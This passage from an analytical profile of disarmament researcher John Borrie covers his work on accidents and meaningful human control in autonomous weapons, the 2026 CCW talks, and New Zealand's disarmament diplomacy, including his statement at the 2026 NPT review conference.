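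Borrie compares nuclear command to a dumb-bell. One weight is the largely automated system that detects an attack, the other is the largely automated response, and the bar between them is human assessment. He fears that artificial intelligence will shorten the bar even if no government ever lets a machine launch missiles. An officer who sees only a computer's conclusion and has no time to question it is a weak safeguard.

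Borrie concedes that better systems could also help leaders judge a crisis correctly, and that secrecy makes the balance of benefit and risk hard to assess. More recent work at the same institute supports his concern. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* warns that opaque computer advice can bias a decision-maker towards acting, even when the software is not part of a nuclear weapon system.

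### Unintentional risk in autonomous weapons

By then Borrie had been applying the same ideas to autonomous weapons for several years. On 16 October 2014 he gave a talk in New York on catastrophic accidents and "meaningful human control", the proposed requirement that people keep real control over individual attacks. He spoke again at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 11 April 2016. The invitation, UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), explains that debate had so far focused on the legal and ethical risks of weapons that work as intended.

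In *Unintentional risks*, the slides for the Geneva talk, Borrie (2016) discussed weapons that do not behave as their designers and operators intended. He asked whether anyone had mapped these risks systematically, and whether deciding who is responsible for an attack does enough to prevent an accident.

UNIDIR published a longer treatment that December, *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016). It names no author, lists Borrie only as one of 14 participants in an expert meeting, and cites his New York talk in a note. But Borrie writes in the SIPRI chapter that he was the UNIDIR paper's "principal author". The paper is therefore good evidence of his thinking, although others may have contributed and UNIDIR takes sole responsibility for the views in it.

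The paper makes five observations about safety:

- Accidents are inevitable in complex and tightly coupled systems, and autonomous weapons will probably be both.
- Machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from examples, makes hidden interactions more dangerous because even the operators do not fully understand what the software has learnt.
- Safety always competes with other aims. A commander might order radio silence to surprise the enemy, and so lose the means to watch a weapon and switch it off.
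- Backups can cause accidents, both by making a system harder to understand and by encouraging people to take risks.
- Designers build their own values and assumptions into a system, including how much risk they think acceptable.

UNIDIR gives the example of a weapon that may at first attack any unidentified moving vehicle, until an ambulance or a bus full of civilians appears. Designers might train such a weapon on images from an area that civilians had already left. It would pass its tests there because almost every vehicle it met would be a legitimate target. If an army then launched it under radio silence towards a similar area, an ambulance could drive in to collect the wounded while the weapon was in the air.

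The software was trained on few or no ambulances and has not learnt that some vehicles are protected. It matches the ambulance's shape and movement to vehicles it was trained to recognise and attacks, although every component has worked as built. With a radio link, an operator might have a few seconds to intervene, but the screen would show an ordinary target, and the weapon's good record would encourage the operator to trust it. Afterwards, investigators may be unable to determine from the software why it attacked.

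Researchers call this kind of problem distributional shift, meaning that conditions in use differ from those in training. It is not by itself a system accident in Perrow's sense, because one weakness explains the mistake. It becomes more like one when radio silence and an over-trusting operator remove the chances to correct the mistake. The paper tends to conflate the two ideas, although they call for different remedies. More varied training data might teach the software about ambulances, but would not address the radio silence.

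### Why a human operator may not be enough

Many experts responded to such worries by proposing teams that combine a machine's speed with a person's judgement. UNIDIR doubts that this would be enough. Research in aerospace has found that automation can increase operators' workload while making them less aware of what is happening. People also come to trust a machine that is usually right and stop looking for signs that it is wrong. They tend to overestimate how well they understand a system, so they may predict its behaviour poorly.

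A person in this position could take the blame for an attack they had no real chance to prevent. The paper calls such people "designated scapegoats" and adds that punishing them would do little to prevent the next accident.

The paper claims only that human operators are insufficient on their own. The evidence supports that claim but does not show that removing operators would be safer. Petrov looks like a counterexample, and the paper credits individual human judgement with averting nuclear disaster more than once. But Petrov distrusted his equipment and could work out what a real American attack would look like. The operator of a fast autonomous weapon may have neither advantage.

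### Policy options and replies

UNIDIR offers governments three options. The first is to prohibit autonomous weapons, or to suspend their introduction until states agree on standards for preventing accidents and verifying compliance. The paper suggests a broad rule with lists that members could update, and argues that anyone who wants to introduce such a weapon should have to show that it is safe. The prospects for this "seem dim", according to the paper. The second option is to agree on technical standards, testing procedures and fail-safe measures, as some legal scholars had suggested. At the least, diplomats in the CCW could start to discuss accidents.

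Placing the burden of proof on the weapon's sponsors is appealing for the same reason as with the M85, because they know the most about the weapon and have the most to gain. But the paper does not set a standard of proof. An autonomous weapon might make terrible mistakes and still kill fewer civilians than soldiers with ordinary weapons in the same battle. Approval would then depend on whether governments demand near-perfect safety or only an improvement.

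Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst who spoke on the same panel as Borrie in April 2016, accepts much of Borrie's diagnosis. His paper *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Center for a New American Security, 2016) cites Borrie's New York talk as a related analysis. Scharre assumes that an autonomous weapon can do its job lawfully under most conditions. He calls this assumption contestable, but it helps his argument by narrowing the question to what happens on the rare occasions when a generally good weapon fails.

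At the panel, Scharre also warned of a "flash war", in which opposing weapons set each other off too quickly for people to intervene, as trading programs have done in financial markets. UNIDIR cites his paper for its thorough analysis of how people and machines can work together while people remain able to intervene. Scharre thus puts more weight on design than UNIDIR, which agrees that design matters but holds that governments must also limit which systems anyone may build and use.

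Advocates of risk-based regulation would regulate autonomous weapons according to the risks each poses. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues observe that governments increasingly approach the subject as risk management, and argue that this requires a shared method of assessing the risks. With such a method, regulators could distinguish a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles over open sea from a weapon that hunts for people in a town. This would be harder under a single prohibition, and states that already own defensive guns would be unlikely to accept one.

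Accident research suggests caution about risk assessments, because assessors can only include the failures they have thought of, and Perrow's theory is about the ones they have not. Borrie and colleagues, writing about nuclear weapons and power plants, warn policymakers not to take official probability limits as a measure of actual safety. This is a good argument for wide safety margins but a weaker one against assessing risk at all, since deciding to ban a weapon also requires some judgement of how dangerous it is.

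### Machine learning since 2016

In 2016, the year the AlphaGo program beat a top human player at Go, UNIDIR wrote in the paper that nobody could formally prove how a learning system would behave, and that techniques for examining what it had learnt were crude. Researchers have since proved limited properties of some small neural networks. They also have better tools for tracing what larger networks represent, but still cannot fully explain how one works.

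The paper also mentions Google's self-driving cars, which had covered more than two million kilometres in road tests but were not ready for production. Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, now carries passengers in driverless cars. Long testing can evidently make a learning system dependable enough for public roads, even if nobody can prove how it will behave. War is harder because an enemy will look for ways to make a weapon fail, whereas other drivers mostly want to avoid a crash.

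UNIDIR's later research explains the original concern more precisely. *Known Unknowns* (2021) finds that the harsh and changing conditions of war prevent systems from collecting the kind of data they were built and tested for. UNIDIR expects failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". A 2022 study of the screens and controls that operators use with autonomous weapons concludes that the value of these interfaces depends on training, context and the operator's task as well as on good design.

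### Meaningful human control and the CCW talks

The campaign group Article 36 was using the phrase "meaningful human control" by 2013, and governments have argued about it since. Most agree, according to UNIDIR, that it must mean more than a chance to abort an attack at the last moment, but they have struggled to define the human role. Lawyers usually ask whether a commander can judge an attack under the laws of war and answer for it afterwards. Borrie's work adds a safety test of whether anyone can see what the weapon is doing and has time to stop it. This test is stricter, and armies may resist it because it would reduce the speed and secrecy that make autonomy attractive.

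SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* finds that states generally want people to keep control of nuclear decisions but do not agree on what that involves.

The CCW's members had a chance to decide on rules for autonomous weapons at their review conference in Geneva in November 2026. During the conference, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged them to act at once to preserve meaningful human control. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted a large majority of the 128 members in favour of binding rules. But the CCW decides by consensus, and the United States was among the states that opposed a mandate to negotiate such rules.

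The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with a compromise. Government experts will continue drafting rules until 2028 and will recommend whether the text should be legally binding (日本時事新聞, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, 2026). Campaigners called this the lowest common denominator, while the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcomed "a significant step forward" (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). As of December 2026, the members have not agreed to make the rules binding, and any state that opposed binding rules in November can do so again when the experts report.

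## Present work for the New Zealand government

Borrie again works for the New Zealand government, which he represented in Geneva from 1999 to 2002. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network lists him as Special Adviser on Disarmament at the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade in Wellington. No public source gives his start date in the post, which he took up after leaving UNIDIR, but he was speaking for New Zealand by May 2026. Nothing since then suggests that he has changed jobs.

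He is also a member of the network, which brings together more than 100 former leaders, officials and scholars from 18 countries in Asia and the Pacific. It tries to persuade policymakers to contain, reduce and eventually eliminate nuclear weapons. New Zealand's government wants the same, so his membership isn't evidence that he disagrees with official policy.

Borrie appears to have no public signed articles or talks from 2024 to 2026, and the network's page for his articles lists none. The evidence for these years therefore comes from official documents, which state the government's position. The only one known to name him is a speech at the 2026 NPT review conference.

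The International Security and Disarmament Division of the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade advises ministers and carries out disarmament policy, according to the ministry's *Disarmament, non-proliferation, and arms control*. In response to an information request, the ministry (2025) reported that the division had the equivalent of 36.6 full-time staff, including those posted abroad. Borrie's title suggests that he works in or closely with this division.

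### The disarmament strategy for 2024 to 2026

The division works from the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *New Zealand Disarmament and Arms Control Strategy 2024-2026*, which sets seven objectives in three areas. The first, nuclear disarmament, has the highest priority. The second is humanitarian law and the protection of civilians, and the third covers outer space and autonomous weapons.

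The ministry argues that disarmament doesn't have to wait for relations between states to improve, because past agreements have helped to improve them. The opposing view is that governments disarm only once they feel safe. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) includes an example that gives the ministry some support. States at the 1985 NPT review conference reached consensus even though nuclear arsenals were near their Cold War peak and Israel had destroyed a reactor in Iraq. But they reached it because the United States and the Soviet Union both chose to cooperate, which a small state can encourage but can't bring about.

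New Zealand also supports the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 2021 and bans the weapons outright for its members. In 2024 New Zealand and Malaysia were leading the members' work on verification, or how to check that a state has given up its weapons. The ministry expects the treaty to work partly by adding to the stigma against nuclear weapons. Borrie had a similar hope for the cluster munitions ban, but Russia and others outside that treaty have kept using the weapons. Stigma will probably affect nuclear arsenals even less, because the states that own them consider them essential to national survival.

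The second area includes the treaties on cluster munitions and landmines. In the speech *Conference on Disarmament* (New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, 2025), disarmament ambassador Deborah Geels called both treaties highly successful and said it was troubling to see members taking steps to leave. She also urged the Conference on Disarmament to drop its consensus rule, which in her view had "hobbled" it. Borrie has criticised consensus in much the same way in work published under his own name. But New Zealand had by then watched the conference fail to negotiate a treaty for almost three decades, so Geels could easily have reached that view without his help.

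New Zealand has had a national policy on autonomous weapons since November 2021. The government seeks new, legally binding international rules and supports interim measures until states agree on them. Because the CCW was moving slowly, New Zealand also promoted a 2023 resolution in the UN General Assembly, where resolutions can pass by majority vote. The non-binding resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of states and others on how to proceed.

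The ministry says it has legal, political and ethical concerns about these weapons, mainly about decisions to kill without adequate human control. It doesn't discuss accidents, which are the subject of Borrie's research on these weapons. The strategy doesn't name him, and no public source records that he helped write it or worked on the resolution.

### The UN panel on the effects of nuclear war

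In 2024, New Zealand and Ireland proposed that the UN set up a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. Ireland's ambassador, Fergal Mythen, spoke for both countries in the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Joint statement on behalf of Ireland and New Zealand introducing draft resolution*, arguing that the public needed an accurate and up-to-date account of what such a war would do. The United Nations noted when the panel's members took up their posts that its last broad study of the subject dated from 1988. Climate modelling has advanced a great deal since then.

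Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (2024) reports that 144 states voted for the proposal in the Assembly's disarmament committee. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against it, China voted for it and the United States abstained. The full Assembly approved it on 24 December by 136 votes to 3, with 29 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024).

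The Secretary-General chose 21 scientists, who serve in a personal capacity. The UN General Assembly asked them to examine the effects of nuclear war, from local to global, over periods from days to decades. They cover climate, radiation, public health, farming and the world economy, and may commission new studies, including computer models. *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), names Ana María Cetto as chair. The Assembly will consider the final report in 2027.

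This is close to the approach Borrie took at UNIDIR, where he and Caughley studied whether relief agencies could cope with a nuclear explosion. It also starts from harm to people, as the campaign against cluster munitions did. The panel has evidence from Hiroshima, Nagasaki and nuclear tests, but it will have to depend on models for the effects of a large nuclear war.

Supporters of deterrence could also accept every finding without changing their policy, since they think fear of these consequences prevents war. The report may matter more to countries far from any likely battlefield. If the panel finds that a regional nuclear war would ruin harvests on other continents, governments there could argue that they too bear the risk and are owed an explanation. The panel's mandate does not include estimating the likelihood of war, the main question in Borrie's later research. No public source shows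 that he had a part in the proposal.

### The NPT statement of 1 May 2026

Borrie spoke on 1 May 2026 in the committee on disarmament at the NPT's eleventh review conference, which was held in New York from 27 April to 22 May. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade labels the text a New Zealand statement "delivered by Dr. John Borrie" and doesn't say who drafted it. New Zealand's ambassador to the UN, Carolyn Schwalger, took many of the same positions in the general debate.

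New Zealand began with New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, which expired in February with nothing to replace it. Kimball (2026) notes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that the two countries are without agreed limits for the first time since 1972. New Zealand added that all five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) were modernising their arsenals, that veiled nuclear threats had become more common, and that the norm against nuclear testing was under pressure. It concluded that work on Article VI, the NPT's disarmament obligation, had stalled and in key respects was "moving backwards".

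The facts bear this out. Chatham House describes an accelerating Chinese build-up, an announced French expansion and an American threat to resume testing.

New Zealand also warned that continued failure to disarm would weaken the treaty's barrier against the spread of nuclear weapons, since other states gave them up in return for a promise of disarmament. This warning is harder to assess, because the treaty has survived long periods of slow disarmament and far fewer states have nuclear weapons than analysts feared in the 1960s. Schwalger added that some states facing nuclear threats were beginning to ask whether they needed nuclear weapons of their own. Such states would be acting more out of fear of attack than anger at a broken promise, and smaller arsenals elsewhere might not reassure them. New Zealand's appeal to governments to tone down their nuclear rhetoric addresses this fear more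 directly.

### Crisis communication between China and the United States

New Zealand's most specific request was for China and the United States to "move beyond stand-offs over formats and agenda". It wanted them to make sure they could talk in a crisis, and to discuss what guardrails might prevent one. It pointed out that Russia and the United States already had long-standing channels.

Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the United States had proposed arms control talks among several nuclear powers and accused China of a secret nuclear test in 2020. That same week, on 29 April, the Chinese official Sun Xiaobo replied that China had "no interest" in such talks and said the country with the largest arsenal was trying to shift its responsibilities onto others.

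New Zealand was asking for less than arms control. China could agree to a crisis line without accepting any limit on its forces, and the United States could agree without giving up its demand for wider talks. Both would benefit from a line if a radar fault or a collision at sea looked like an attack. The request also fits the proposals in the 2017 volume on nuclear risk that Borrie co-edited. But a line is of little use unless both sides answer it, and New Zealand did not say what kind of arrangement it had in mind.

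### Six minimum elements and the final draft

The statement ended with what New Zealand considered the least that an outcome on disarmament should do:

- recommit members, without qualification, to a world free of nuclear weapons, in the belief that nobody must ever use them again
- reaffirm the treaty's obligations and related commitments
- express concern about nuclear threats and the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons
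- improve transparency and accountability
- reinforce the norm against nuclear testing
- spare no effort to bring every state into the treaty

The conference closed on 22 May, the third in a row to end without a consensus document, so it adopted none of the six. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had revised his draft several times, and the last version shows how far the members might have gone.

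The draft's wording on testing was weakened the least. Flatoff and Kimball report that most members resisted American attempts to remove support for the treaty banning nuclear tests. The draft called on the nuclear-weapon states to ratify the treaty and to keep their moratoriums on testing.

The result was weaker on the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the draft kept the line that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" but lost its references to the urgency of disarmament. New Zealand had wanted members to rule out any use of nuclear weapons, which goes further than rejecting nuclear war. The passages on humanitarian consequences stayed in the draft but were weakened or shortened.

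Accounts differ on how the draft treated the earlier commitments, which include the 13 steps that Borrie's former ambassador, Clive Pearson, helped to broker in 2000. Kimball writes that the draft would have reaffirmed the decisions of 1995, 2000 and 2010. An InDepthNews article (2026), based on a comparison of the last two drafts, says it only "recalled" them. The difference matters in diplomacy because a government can recall a promise without accepting that it still applies.

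New Zealand had put the most work into transparency. With Ireland and Switzerland, it had proposed that the nuclear-weapon states report on their disarmament and that other members discuss the reports with them. According to *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026), a draft of 21 May came close to this. It would have given each of the five nuclear-weapon states a session at every review conference, with questions collected from other members in advance. According to *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), by the next day the president had limited the sessions to the next review cycle, dropped the word "interactive" and moved the sessions to a "private plenary", which probably meant without civil society.

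The last element, universal membership, depends mainly on states outside the treaty, such as India, Israel and Pakistan, so a conference document could do little to achieve it.

The immediate cause of the failure was a paragraph on Iran. The United States insisted that the text say Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the president had removed criticism of American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The president decided not to put the draft to the members.

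The United States then proposed adopting the section on the review process as a separate decision, which might have preserved the reporting sessions. Russia and China opposed the proposal, and it also failed. Chatham House thinks another dispute might have blocked the document even without Iran, and notes that the five nuclear-weapon states had together forced the removal of a call to begin disarmament negotiations. The draft called only for "constructive dialogue" from them.

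Some observers had argued beforehand that the treaty doesn't need an agreed document at every conference, and its legal obligations remain in force without one. Elbahtimy calls this argument "self-soothing", because a treaty also depends on its members' political support. New Zealand and its partners in the New Agenda Coalition said afterwards that they had expected more flexibility from the nuclear-weapon states. The next review conference is in 2031.

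### Government policy and Borrie's signed work

Parts of the 1 May statement resemble Borrie's writing. New Zealand told the nuclear-weapon states to make progress to "substantiate their claims" to being responsible, which is close to his argument that the burden of proof belongs with governments that keep the weapons. The statement's emphasis on humanitarian consequences matches the research he was doing at UNIDIR in the 2010s. He may have written these passages, but another New Zealand official could also have written them, since the country opposed nuclear weapons long before his career began.

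Elsewhere the statement is more cautious than the work he published under his own name. In 2006 he criticised the members of the Biological Weapons Convention for limiting themselves to what the United States would accept. In 2026 he told the NPT's members that "modest progress" on transparency would show good faith. He may have become more patient, or may have been presenting a position his government thought could win consensus.

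He also said very little about automation, mentioning only that "novel strategic technologies" were adding to nuclear risk. The six elements did not include human control over nuclear weapons, a central concern of his 2019 chapter for SIPRI. An earlier draft of the outcome document had called for states to maintain such control at all times, but the president removed the passage before the final day. Borrie didn't explain in the statement why New Zealand left human control off its list, and the omission isn't evidence that he has stopped worrying about it.
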